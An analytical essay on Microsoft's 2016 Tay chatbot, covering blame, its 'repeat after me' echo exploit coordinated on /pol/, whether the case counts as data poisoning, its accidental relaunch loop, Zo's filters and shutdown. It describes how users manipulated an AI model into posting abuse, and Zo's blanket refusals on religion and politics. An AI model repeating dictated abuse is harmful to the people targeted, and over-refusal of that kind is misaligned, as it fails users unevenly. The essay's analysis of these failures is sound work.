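The legal writer Matt Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, noted that most headlines were about the people who had corrupted Tay and few about its designers. He doubted that Quinn or Gervais would sue over a chatbot's tweets, but asked whom the law should hold liable when a more important system learns bad behaviour from the people who use it.

Scherer had some sympathy for designers. Rules of politeness depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time, so nobody can program them all in advance. Restrictions that keep a system from learning bad things may also keep it from learning good ones. A notice asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would not have stopped anyone who wanted to corrupt it.

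Scherer still thought it would be a mistake to put most of the blame on a system's "teachers". It may be impossible to find out where a system picked something up, particularly if it sends nearly 100,000 tweets in a day. If bad behaviour results from thousands of small contributions, it seems unfair to hold any one contributor liable. Some people may not know that a system is learning from them. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems against corruption. He warned that such a duty would be hard to enforce, because developers can work out of sight, in scattered places and on separate components, and can keep secret how the resulting system works.

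Only the last of these obstacles applies to Tay. One company built it, ran it and put its name on it, so a court could easily have identified the defendant. Tracing the teachers, which Scherer considers difficult, would also have been easier for the echo command, since whoever dictated a tweet did so from a Twitter account. But his article assumes that Tay soon learned to say offensive things without prompting, and in those cases it would be hard to trace who had taught it.

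Neff and Nagy question whether anyone can separate the users' part from the chatbot's. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and read them for recurring themes. Some people saw Tay as a victim, an innocent program that bad people had ruined, a view that gives people all the power over the technology. Others saw it as a threat with power over people and compared it to the murderous machines of science fiction. Neff and Nagy find neither explanation satisfying.

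They propose "symbiotic agency" instead, meaning that users and chatbot acted through each other. Agency here is the capacity to act and have effects. Tay needed messages from people to say anything, and people needed Tay to get the effect they wanted. Users' ideas about what a chatbot was for shaped what they tried. Microsoft had intended Tay as entertainment, but many users treated it as a measure of what humanity is like, or as something to break.

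Neff and Nagy's account describes the evening of 23 March well and explains why neither the /pol/ thread nor the software would have caused the scandal alone. But it doesn't establish who should apologise, pay damages or change their conduct, and they don't claim that it does. An accident can depend on the actions of two people even when only one of them was careless, so showing that both sides contributed doesn't show that both were to blame.

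*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) addresses this question, starting from what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they could predict and control. Matthias argued in 2004 that if the operators of a learning machine can neither predict nor control what it does, it seems wrong to hold them responsible for it, and the machine cannot bear responsibility either. If this argument applied to Tay, nobody would be to blame for the tweets that no user dictated.

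Miller and colleagues argue that Tay's unpredictability does not excuse Microsoft. The company could not predict each tweet, but it could foresee that it would be unable to, and it chose to release Tay anyway.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues distinguish responsibility from accountability. In their view, everyone who contributed to Tay's behaviour, including the designers and users, is responsible for it. Only those who developed the chatbot and put it into service are accountable, meaning that they must explain and justify what happened and prevent it from happening again. Users should answer for the messages they wrote, but not for Tay's. This distinction is sensible, but it fits the echo command badly, because the command made Tay tweet the user's own text.

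The study also examined how the press had assigned blame in 56 news stories from Spanish and English-language outlets. Twitter users were blamed in 40 percent of the stories, and Microsoft in 17 percent. A third described an orchestrated attack as the cause, much as Lee had, and 21 percent repeated remarks from Nadella's conference speech. A third of the stories treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed. Only 12 percent presented women or the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted as the victims. The study concluded that the press had largely adopted Microsoft's version of events.

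The sample is small, and its stated period, April to November 2016, leaves out the days in March when the story broke. Scherer's impression of the early headlines suggests that coverage in those days was similar, but he added that most of the stories themselves said or implied that Microsoft should have known better.

A quarter of the stories said that Tay had become a mirror of the worst of humanity. The BBC's report on the apology, for example, attributed Tay's views to "nurture, not nature" and concluded that people on the internet can be cruel. On this view, Microsoft did little wrong beyond releasing Tay. New America accepts the comparison but calls the image "profoundly mediated", because Microsoft chose the training text, the filters and the site. The comparison also misrepresents Twitter users. Tay's most notorious tweets resulted largely from people trying to make it say something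 shocking, so they reveal little about the average user.

*AI & Trust*, a recent teaching case from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, moves the discussion from blame to prevention. It asks students whether there are AI products they would rather not see on sale because they don't trust other customers to use them reasonably. On this view, a developer who expects some users to be malicious has to make a product that works despite them, and those users' guilt does not reduce the developer's.

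### Agreements and missing facts

These writers all agree that the abusers were responsible for what they wrote, and none seriously proposes to blame Tay. They also agree that Microsoft missed something it should have caught, since Lee said so himself. Their remaining disagreements depend largely on facts that Microsoft has never published.

Microsoft's share of the blame depends partly on what happened in testing, and on when employees first saw the abuse and why they waited to switch Tay off. If testers noticed that the echo command would repeat anything and the team kept it regardless, Microsoft was reckless. If they spent weeks trying to make Tay say terrible things and never thought of the command, Lee could fairly call it an oversight. A ten-minute delay while somebody found the right manager would be excusable, but a decision to keep collecting data would not.

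The most important question is whether Tay learned from its users. If it did, the warnings about learning software apply directly, and the blame for some tweets may be spread over thousands of people who each contributed a little. If it did not, the users who dictated tweets were to blame for their words, and Microsoft was to blame for publishing them unread and for every offensive reply its own software produced.

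## Whether Tay learned the abuse or only repeated it

Tay could have produced its abusive tweets in three ways, each of which would have left different evidence. First, the echo command could have copied a user's text into a single tweet and stored nothing. If so, each abusive tweet should match a message a user had sent moments earlier, and its wording should not appear in Tay's conversations with other people.

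Tay could also have assembled offensive sentences from text it already held at launch. If so, both friendly and hostile users should have received offensive replies from the first hours, and those replies should have had little to do with what trolls were sending.

If Tay learned from users' messages as it ran, it would have repeated some of their abuse later to people who had not asked for it. Distinctive phrases should have resurfaced hours after a user sent them, and abusive replies to innocent messages should have become more common during the day. Tweets that merely agreed with the previous message are not evidence of learning, because a chatbot can draw on the current conversation without changing in any lasting way. For example, Tay did not need to learn anything to agree with the user who blamed Jews for the September 11 attacks.

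All three could have happened on the same day, so the dispute is really about how much of the abuse each one explains.

### How the echo command worked

The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer read Tay's conversations on Twitter and described a typical exchange on his blog, flyingpenguin. A user wrote "repeat after me", and Tay answered that it would do its best. The user then sent something offensive, and Tay repeated it word for word in a tweet. The user shared a screenshot of that tweet, which showed Tay's name above the abuse but not the instruction that had produced it. Ottenheimer compared this to recording your own voice, playing it back and announcing that the tape recorder is alive.

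Anyone who opened the full conversation could usually see that a user had told Tay what to say, because users rarely deleted their instructions. But many people saw only screenshots, which became much harder to check after Microsoft deleted Tay's tweets.

A programmer can produce this behaviour with two rules. In AIML, the language of the old Alice chatbot, an asterisk in a pattern stands for any text, and a rule can depend on the chatbot's own previous line. In simplified notation:

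```
If the message is REPEAT AFTER ME, reply: I will do my best
If the last reply was I WILL DO MY BEST and the message is *, reply: *
```

The second rule returns the user's text directly. Neither rule examines what the text means or saves it. Microsoft never published Tay's own rules, so this only illustrates how simple the command could have been.

Russell Thomas, the doctoral student who searched the /pol/ threads, also thought the command was a fixed rule. He argued that it was an order, and that software built for conversation does not usually carry out orders. Tay apparently had other fixed rules, such as its prepared answers about Gamergate. In a follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas reported finding public AIML files, derived from a 2001 version of Alice, that contained rules for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He saw them as the source of the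 echo command and argued that Microsoft's quality checks had missed a rule left over from an older version.

This evidence is weaker than the post's title suggests. In the files Thomas found, the reply to "repeat after me" was a refusal to play word games. The online version of Alice that he tried answered the phrase with three dots. Only "repeat this" produced an echo, and the user had to put the text in the same message, whereas Tay waited for the next one. Someone at Microsoft would have had to rewrite Alice's rule to get the behaviour Ottenheimer described, so the rule would not have been simply a leftover. Thomas made a good case that the echo command was a fixed rule, but not that it came from Alice.

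Microsoft may have included the repeat command on purpose. Thomas guessed that developers had used it for testing, but BuzzFeed News called it a game and grouped it with the photo captions among Tay's playful functions. If it was a game, an ordinary quality check would have found it working as intended. The team's mistake, and perhaps the "critical oversight" in Lee's apology, would then have been failing to consider what strangers would ask Tay to repeat.

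### How much of the abuse users dictated

Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". This is the best evidence for the copying explanation, because he looked at conversations and not just screenshots of single tweets. But he published no count and did not explain how he chose the tweets. The sample he posted was small and, as he said, not random. "Almost always" could mean 99 percent or 80, and at 80 percent Tay would have produced a fifth of the objectionable tweets without dictation.

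He also overstated how far The Verge agreed with him. He quoted its finding that many of Tay's nastiest tweets came from copying users, and said this matched his own conclusion. His quotation ends there, but in the next sentence of the AI Incident Database's copy of the article, The Verge reported that some of Tay's weirder remarks had "come out unprompted".

Thomas at first took the opposite view. He wrote that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse and recombine it, and that further trolling had reinforced it. He withdrew this the same day, after searching for later tweets that reused dictated text and finding none. This result carries some weight because he had expected to find some. But he had only a few hours and could search only the tweets that were still visible, so he could easily have missed a few cases.

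Thomas also questioned the evidence that Tay had produced some of the abuse without the command. Business Insider had reported that users dictated some of the offensive tweets but not all. Thomas noticed that the site's screenshots seemed to come from the trolls' own posts and not from the original conversations, so the trolls could have left the command out.

BuzzFeed News reported that users fed Tay poisonous language until it began to "regurgitate" it independently. But neither of the article's examples, the echo command and the photo game, requires learning. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, wrote that Tay drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. He inferred this largely from a developer's promise that Tay would get smarter, which shows what Microsoft hoped for but doesn't establish what Tay did within sixteen hours.

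Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, go further, saying that Tay learned the phrases it repeated on command and added them to its vocabulary. They reproduce four tweets that seem to show a gradual decline. Tay first calls humans "super cool", then says it hates everybody, then attacks feminists and finally praises Hitler. They say the change from the first tweet to the second took minutes, but the times in their table are more than twelve hours apart.

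Those times also weaken the case that Tay learned the abuse. The table dates the friendly tweet to 8:32 pm on 23 March and the others to 8:59, 11:41 and 11:45 the next morning. These cannot be Eastern times, because Tay was already offline by that morning. The four tweets span 15 hours and 13 minutes, and Tay was online for only 16 hours and 6 minutes, so the friendly one must date from Tay's first hour and the three hostile ones from after 8:40 pm Eastern. By then, instructions for the echo command had been on /pol/ for at least about 45 minutes. The apparent decline may reflect when people discovered the command. The line about hating everybody, in which Tay also calls itself a nice person, sounds like an old joke that could have been in its original text.

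### Two replies that nobody seems to have dictated

Copying cannot explain everything Tay said, and the clearest exception is its claim that Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The Guardian noticed it first, and The Verge used it as its example of an unprompted remark. Ottenheimer dismissed it as an illogical line from an "invested attack", although the conversation had been quite ordinary. Thomas recovered the exchange from Google's stored copy of the page and agreed that nobody had used the echo command.

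Thomas thought the reply was a typical product of software that builds sentences from a large collection of text. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian instead of an atheist, Tay might have said that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. That sentence would have had the same structure with different names, and people would have found it silly but harmless. On this explanation, Tay connected atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler because people often mention them together.

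Online learning could also explain the reply, since users of /pol/ may already have been writing to Tay about Hitler for hours. But nobody has produced an earlier message to Tay that made a similar claim about atheism. People were arguing online about atheism and dictators long before 2016, so the connection could easily have come from the public data. Tay more likely assembled the reply from existing text than learned it from users' messages.

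Tay's denial of the Holocaust is harder to interpret. According to The Washington Times (2016), a user had asked, "Did the Holocaust happen?" Tay's reply that "it was made up" may express an opinion it picked up from antisemites, but the same words could answer a question about almost any event. If Tay used stored replies, as XiaoIce did, it could have found a similar question about a rumour or a film and returned the answer somebody once gave to that question. Tay could then have given this reply even if nobody in its training text or on Twitter had denied the Holocaust.

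Hostile users may also have told Tay that the Holocaust was made up, and Tay may have repeated this to someone else. The reply is too short to show which of these happened. It would help to know what Tay said when other people asked the same question. If it gave a mixture of answers from the morning onwards, they probably came from stored text. If it gave sensible answers until the abuse began and denials afterwards, it probably learned the denials.

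Some specialists thought Tay must have been learning as it went. The AI entrepreneur Dennis Mortensen argued, in an article in the AI Incident Database, that Tay needed fresh material to talk about the weather or the news, because "today is the day it happened". That is fair, but Microsoft could have supplied this material from a news feed without letting Tay learn from its users. Louis Rosenberg, who also ran an AI company, compared Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar that picks up bad words, according to Best Practice AI. Ottenheimer also called Tay a parrot, but he meant one that repeats a phrase immediately and then forgets it.

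Chatbots of that period could learn abuse. In 2014 Anthony Garvan made Bot or Not?, a game in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program. The program learned from its earlier conversations, and NDTV included it in a history of racist bots because its behavior worsened after the game became popular on Reddit. XiaoIce also reused its users' conversations, but only after engineers had filtered them. If Tay worked like XiaoIce, Microsoft may have intended it to learn from users through later updates and taken it offline before the first one.

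Most of the notorious tweets whose context is known probably came from the echo command. The others most likely came from text that Tay had from the start. Every published tweet can be explained without online learning, but so many tweets are missing that nobody outside Microsoft can rule it out.

### How Tay became an example of data poisoning

Data poisoning is the corruption of a learning system through its inputs. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have marked as spam. If attackers send it spam full of ordinary words such as "meeting" or "invoice", the filter may start to treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail.

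Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, give a mathematical version. Let T be the normal training data, P the attacker's additions and V a set of clean examples for testing. The attacker solves a problem within a problem:

```
choose P to maximise L(V, w*)
where w* is the w that minimises the training loss on T and P together
```

Here w stands for the system's internal settings, and L measures its errors on the clean examples. Training on the mixed data produces the settings w*, which the attacker wants to perform as badly as possible. P affects the result only by changing w*, so an attack that doesn't change the system's settings is not poisoning in this sense. *Poison Training Data*, a shorter definition from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, also requires a change to the model's underlying data or the labels on that data.

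If the echo command only copied text, it was not data poisoning by this standard, because a user could dictate a thousand tweets without changing Tay. Ottenheimer calls the command a backdoor and compares it to a shop's card terminal that still accepts test cards. The comparison describes the fault well, but "unprotected command" would be clearer than "backdoor", which Biggio and Roli use for a hidden flaw that an attacker builds into a trained model.

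Poisoning is also the wrong label for offensive replies that Tay assembled from its original text, unless somebody had planted that text in advance. Microsoft's filtering would have been at fault for those replies. The label fits users' abuse only if their messages changed what Tay later said to other people. It would then fit even if the users were not organised, because they sent the abuse to corrupt the chatbot.

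Biggio and Roli nevertheless wrote that Tay became racist "after being poisoned". They cited one Wired article and did not discuss the echo command. They wanted to show that poisoning was more than an academic exercise, and real cases were scarce. Their other example was an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky had poisoned its competitors' products, which Kaspersky denied. Tay was famous, and nobody disputed that it had posted the tweets.

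The catalogue of attacks that Microsoft and its partners published in 2020 gave the label more authority. It was renamed ATLAS the following year, according to course notes by Yee Wei Law. According to the "Tay Poisoning" entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), Tay used its conversations as training data, attackers skewed that data with the echo command, and Tay then repeated the abuse unprompted to innocent users.

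This account is right only if text from the echo command entered Tay's training data and reappeared in its replies in the four and a half hours before the takedown. Thomas looked for such cases and found none. The best-known unprompted reply, about Gervais, probably came too early to be an example.

The best reason to believe the entry is that it lists Microsoft as the source of the report, and Microsoft had the records. The company's first statement after the takedown, an email quoted by Snopes, also mentioned learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". These statements deserve more weight than a journalist's guess. But Microsoft has never supported them by showing a tweet together with the earlier message Tay learned it from. Learning was also a more flattering explanation than a command that let anyone dictate a tweet. The entry's four references are Lee's apology,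 an IEEE Spectrum article and two databases of AI failures, and the apology does not claim that Tay learned the abuse.

Later writers have mostly repeated the data poisoning label. Tallam (2025), in *Decoding the Black Box*, blames a lack of safeguards against data poisoning and cites a single source from 2016. eCampusOntario's open textbook *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* uses Tay as an example. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, lists Tay first among four "real-world" cases and says attackers exploited its real-time learning, but notes that Microsoft never disclosed the technical nature of the vulnerability.

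Two of Hershkovitz's other cases are research demonstrations. One showed that an attacker could corrupt 0.01 percent of a large training collection for about $60, and the other altered a model's recommended doses of a blood thinner. Security writers in 2026 still had few public incidents to cite, which may explain why Tay remains on their lists. None of these later works adds evidence about how Tay produced its tweets, so their repeated use of the label "poisoning" does not make it more likely to be right.

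### Records that would settle the question

Microsoft could have answered most of this question with a log of Tay's conversations. A simple search would show which abusive tweets immediately followed an echo command, and therefore what share of the abuse users dictated. Another search could show whether distinctive phrases from those users later appeared in Tay's replies to other people.

Comparing Tay's software at launch and at takedown would give even better evidence about learning. If Microsoft kept a copy from each point, including the stored replies, engineers could check whether anything had changed. They could also ask both copies about Ricky Gervais and the Holocaust, repeatedly in case Tay chose its replies partly at random. If the launch copy gave the same offensive answers, no Twitter user had needed to teach them to Tay. If only the later copy gave them, Tay had almost certainly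 learned them in public.

Microsoft may have deleted Tay's conversation logs by the spring of 2017 because it had a one-year limit on keeping conversations. It has not published the logs, Tay's rules or any comparison of the two versions.

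## The accidental relaunch and how complete the shutdown was

After the takedown, Microsoft kept Tay's software and continued to work on it. Six days later, on Wednesday 30 March 2016, Tay started tweeting again in the middle of the night in the US. It posted jokes about drugs, got stuck replying to itself and sent thousands of nearly identical tweets before Microsoft took it offline again. The relaunch did little harm, but it helps show how thorough the first shutdown had been.

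### Fifteen minutes on 30 March

Tay came back shortly after midnight Pacific time (3 am Eastern), according to Russell Thomas, quoted in The Loop's *Microsoft’s troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016). Meyer's *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016) links to a user's tweet about the incident. The tweet's ID dates it to 3:22 am Eastern, which is consistent with Thomas's account.

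In one tweet, Tay said it was smoking "kush", slang for cannabis, in front of the police. Another showed the actor Jim Carrey at a computer, with a caption in which Tay called itself "the lamest piece of technology", according to Know Your Meme. Tay then repeatedly tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest". At some point it also tweeted "I blame it on the alcohol", which HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* (2016) interpreted as an apology for the spam.

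Reporters disagreed about whether the drug joke came before or after the repeated sentence. SiliconANGLE and International Business Times' *TayandYou Twitter Bot* put it before, while Bolton (2016), in *TayTweets*, put it after and mentioned a few more foul-mouthed tweets. The first order seems more likely because more reports support it, but nobody could check once the tweets were no longer public.

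Thomas counted more than 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, or about 280 a minute, nearly three times Tay's average rate during its first release. The same figures on several news sites all come from him. Silicon Republic (2016) wrote that Tay had held fairly civil conversations before the drug joke, so the whole relaunch may have lasted longer than those 15 minutes. Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) reported that Tay was offline again within minutes of getting stuck. Microsoft also made the account private, which hid its tweets from everyone who did not already follow it.

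### How a chatbot gets stuck replying to itself

A Twitter bot usually watches for tweets that contain its account name and answers them. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that "You are too fast" was Tay's automatic reply to anyone who wrote to it too often. International Business Times noticed that Tay had put its own name, @TayandYou, at the start of these tweets. Together, these two details are enough to produce an endless loop. In simplified form, the rule would have been:

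```
For every new tweet that contains @TayandYou:
    if its sender has been writing too often,
    post "@sender You are too fast, please take a rest..."
```

This rule works well when the sender is a person. But once Tay posts a tweet containing its own name, the rule treats that tweet as a message from a user called @TayandYou. Tay's reply also contains its name, so the rule applies again. Since Tay posts several tweets a second, it always counts as writing too often. The loop continues until someone stops the program or Twitter blocks the account.

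Microsoft never explained how Tay's name got into the first of these tweets. The software may have addressed its replies to everyone named in the message it was answering, including Tay itself. This would also explain why the tweets contained other people's account names, as Thomas noticed. Meyer likewise described Tay as talking to itself and several other accounts.

The loop also gave Tay an unusually large audience. Twitter normally showed a reply only in the feeds of people who followed both the sender and the account named at the start, so during the first release most of Tay's followers did not see its replies to strangers unless they went looking for them. When Tay replied to itself, the two accounts were the same, so the replies could appear in all its followers' feeds. International Business Times put the number of followers at 214,000. Rivas and colleagues put it at over 50,000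 for the first 24 hours, so most of these people had probably followed Tay after it became notorious.

ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* reported that people who tried unfollowing Tay still got a flood of tweets, and that some had to block the account. This would make sense if the tweets mentioned them, because Twitter notified users of mentions even from accounts they didn't follow.

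Programmers can prevent such a loop by making a bot ignore tweets from its own account. A cap on tweets per minute would also have contained the damage. Tay either never had these protections or lost them in the version Microsoft was testing.

### Microsoft's explanation and the hacking theory

Microsoft said Tay had been "inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period of time" during testing. According to a Reuters report published by Gadgets 360 as *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*, the company had been fixing the previous week's problems. Microsoft did not say what it was testing, how the test version became connected to the public account, or who noticed.

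Thomas instead theorized that somebody had hacked the account. He thought the new tweets looked nothing like the old ones, and the last one was a picture of binary code that spelled "u suck". HotHardware found this compelling. An intruder with the account's password could have posted without running Tay's software, so on this theory the chatbot might have stayed off the whole time.

Microsoft's explanation is more likely. A loop accounts for the change in style, and it would be odd for an intruder to post an automatic warning about writing too fast thousands of times. The binary insult also fits a cheeky chatbot with some lines written by comedians. ZDNet interpreted the company's statement as meaning that nobody had hacked the account. Microsoft might have preferred not to admit to a hack, but it was also embarrassing to admit that its own staff had switched Tay on by mistake, hours before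 its chief executive was due to promote chatbots at a conference.

### Mistakes in later accounts

Microsoft relaunched Tay by accident on 30 March. The bot swore, joked about drugs and got stuck in a loop, but none of the reports from that day describes a return of the racism and calls for genocide that had led to the takedown. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, is wrong to say that Microsoft released a "patched" version that day and that the same behaviour returned.

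This mistake matters because Bishop uses Tay to argue that computers cannot understand what they say. If Microsoft had repaired Tay, put it back on Twitter and got the same racist tweets, that would be some evidence that the problem was hard to fix. But nobody outside the company knows whether the version that ran on 30 March contained any repairs, and it was public too briefly to test them.

Some early reports mistakenly treated Tay's return as deliberate. Silicon Republic wrote that Microsoft had switched Tay on overnight and that it seemed better behaved at first. Engadget could not tell whether the return was planned until Microsoft's explanation reached the press. Digital Trends compared the new tweets to those that had led to Tay's first shutdown, although its examples were swear words and the line about alcohol. The Loop's headline stated that someone had hacked Tay, but the article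 called this a theory.

Rivas and colleagues describe the accidental return correctly in one place but list the drug joke among the tweets of the first release. They attribute the listed tweets to users teaching Tay offensive language, which implies that the joke was part of Tay's decline on 23 and 24 March. Reporters saw it on 30 March, after the public had been unable to talk to Tay for six days. The paper also says that Microsoft deleted the Twitter account after the first sixteen hours, but the company kept it, so Tay was able to use it again.

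### How long the abuse went on

Judged by how much harm occurred before the shutdown, Microsoft did poorly. Tay posted roughly 26,000 tweets after instructions for the echo command appeared on /pol/, an estimate based on its average rate, and this period made up more than a quarter of its time online. The estimate assumes that Thomas's times are Pacific. If they were Eastern, it would be about 44,000 tweets.

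Counting from the first /pol/ post about Tay instead gives about 62,000 tweets. Many of these must have gone to people who only wanted to chat. But even if only 1% of the 26,000 later tweets were abusive, Tay posted about 260 abusive tweets after the instructions were publicly available.

On 30 March Microsoft took Tay offline in only about 15 minutes, although it was past midnight at its headquarters. This suggests that the delay the week before came from noticing the abuse or deciding what to do about it, rather than from the technical work of shutting Tay down. The comparison is imperfect because staff who were already testing Tay may have been at their desks, and a flood of identical tweets is easier to recognise as a malfunction than scattered insults in thousands of separate conversations.

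### What survived the deletions

Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets but not other people's copies of them. Trusted Reviews' *Microsoft sorry for AI Twitter chatbot’s neo-Nazi, sex-mad tirades* printed four of the worst, with a note that they had since been deleted. Rivas and colleagues reproduced such tweets in a paper four years later. Digital Watch's *Not just bugs* calls the attempts to delete them "ultimately in vain", which is true of the famous ones, but deletion probably worked for the thousands of tweets that nobody had copied.

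By 30 March Microsoft had apparently deleted far fewer tweets than some reports suggested. The Verge counted more than 96,000 on 24 March, and ZDNet gives a total of 100,000 for the account after the relaunch. The 4,200 new tweets reported by Thomas account for almost the whole difference, so nearly all of the 96,000 must have remained. Inquirer Technology had reported on 24 March that most of the account's messages were gone. Its reporter may have looked only at the main profile page, which left out replies, and almost all of Tay's tweets were replies.

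Deletions resumed after the relaunch. ZDNet saw the tweet count fall to 98,900 and keep dropping, and Business Insider reported that thousands of tweets were disappearing. SiliconANGLE concluded that all the tweets had been deleted, but non-followers would have seen the same thing if the account had been made private. By 31 March, Snopes found the account protected and no tweets visible. The account's more than 200,000 followers could still see any tweets Microsoft had not deleted.

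### Whether "off" stayed off

The takedown of 24 March lasted six days and about three hours. Someone at Microsoft ended it by mistake. The mistake had public consequences because a version of Tay could still post to an account with over 200,000 followers.

Microsoft could have kept an accidental start from reaching the public either by withdrawing the program's permission to post to Tay's Twitter account or by testing the chatbot on a separate account with no followers. When the company stopped Tay on 24 March, it did not remove everything the chatbot needed to start again. That is understandable for a product it hoped to bring back soon, but it meant that an error could restart Tay.

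Making the account private hid Tay's tweets from strangers, but Tay could still have posted to its followers. Business Insider found that Tay had also stopped answering tweets and direct messages, so Microsoft had evidently stopped the program as well. Tay has not returned in the ten years since this second shutdown.

### The promised return and Zo

Lee had written that Tay would come back once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users, and even after the relaunch the company spoke of making "adjustments". Some people wanted Tay back, including Leith (2016), who argued in *Leith on life*, a column from 20 April, that Microsoft owed it to the world to put Tay online again. Microsoft released a different chatbot instead, without ever announcing that it had given up on Tay.

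Microsoft launched Zo on the messaging app Kik in December 2016, nearly nine months after Tay. Kik was a more cautious choice than Twitter because strangers could not read Zo's replies unless a user shared them. Microsoft later brought Zo to other services, including Facebook Messenger, GroupMe, Skype and eventually Twitter. One early conversation with Zo ran to 1,229 turns over 9 hours and 53 minutes, then a record for Microsoft's chatbots.

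Zo's refusal to discuss politics or religion drew complaints. The Hustle's *Why, though?* cites a critique in the online magazine Quartz, which found that Zo would not discuss the Middle East even with a user who said they lived there. Quartz also found that Zo would discuss Christianity but not the Quran or the Torah, whether the user's remark was friendly, hostile or neutral. A filter meant to prevent prejudice therefore treated Muslims and Jews worse than Christians.

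The filter also failed at its main task. In July 2017, in a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". It also gave an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden. Zo may have screened users' messages more carefully than its own replies. A question about healthcare would not set off a filter for religion, so only a check on the answer would have caught the remark. The same is true of Tay's line about Ricky Gervais and Hitler.

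Some of Zo's lapses embarrassed only Microsoft. When Business Insider asked it that month whether Windows 10 was good, Zo answered with a joke about Windows 8. When asked why, Zo called Microsoft's operating system spyware. It later said it preferred Windows 7.

These failures were far milder than Tay's, and Microsoft kept Zo running for more than two and a half years before closing it one service at a time. Zo stopped posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook on 1 March 2019 and stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik on 7 March. Users lost access on Facebook in July and on GroupMe, the last service, on 7 September.

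## The case that Tay shows a misbehaving AI can be switched off

People who make the switch-off objection can cite Tay as a real case, but few writers have set out the argument in full. Tay became famous as a failure, and most people who cite it are interested in how it went wrong.

### "Pulled the plug"

The metaphor of pulling the plug on Tay dates from the first week. eWeek wrote that Microsoft had to pull the plug, and Digital Trends and TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* used the same phrase. Reuters used the plainer "shut down", while The Next Web wrote that Tay "went quiet".

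"Switched off" makes the takedown sound more final than it was. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to restricting or withdrawing AI models after release, distinguishes four kinds of shutdown. A company can take a model off the market, cut the power to the computers that run it, destroy the model and its data, or bar its own staff from releasing it again until independent reviewers agree. Microsoft took Tay off the market, and nothing suggests that it also cut the power. It kept the software and the decision about whether to bring Tay back.

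The phrase also did not imply that the takedown was reassuring. Digital Trends began its article by saying that Tay would be no consolation to readers who feared AI might one day wipe out humanity. Three days after the takedown, the Future of Life Institute (2016), an organisation concerned with extreme risks from new technology, published Scherer's article on Tay. The article was about who should be held responsible for a machine that learns bad behaviour, and its argument did not draw on how easily Tay was shut down.

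### The red button of June 2016

Off switches were in the news less than three months after Tay's shutdown. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) announced that Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked for the institute at Oxford, were presenting research on how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning system safely. Journalists called it a "kill switch" or a "red button", and some thought of Tay.

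Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, told the BBC that the ability to switch a system off instantly was paramount, and that a system able to stop itself when it went wrong would have been useful with Tay. This makes Tay an example of a stop that came too late, because Microsoft had a working switch but took hours to use it. An automatic stop could have shut Tay down sooner if the software had been able to recognise abuse.

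International Business Times' *Google working on emergency killswitch for rouge AI systems* also mentioned Tay, calling it a glimpse of what can happen when AI strays from its purpose. The article did not say that Microsoft had switched the chatbot off, though that was the obvious point to make in a story about kill switches. Myers (2016), in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*, covered the same research for the World Economic Forum without mentioning Tay, and wrote about AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a top human player at the board game Go, and a robot that pricks people's fingers unpredictably.

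### Who cites Tay as a successful shutdown

This argument appears most clearly in a 2023 footnote by O'Brien and colleagues and in half a sentence from 2026. O'Brien and colleagues list Tay with Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days because it made things up, and conclude that companies quite often respond to a malfunctioning model by shutting it down. But they add that neither system had been available long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate to shut down a model once many products do.

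In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) studied 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and cited Tay in half a sentence as an example of a developer simply withdrawing a system. Excluding reports in which AI had played only an incidental part left 1,213 incidents. The system was stopped in 241 of them, about 20 percent. In 76 cases, including Tay's, a company or other private organisation chose to stop it. Those cases make up roughly 6 percent of the 1,213 incidents, so what Microsoft did was unusual.

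The true share of systems that somebody stops is probably higher because, as Perez acknowledges, a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to get into a database of harms. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was over. For example, a shopping centre took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child, and Perez recorded no stop. Still, Perez recorded no stop in four incidents out of five, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people routinely switch off AI systems that cause harm.

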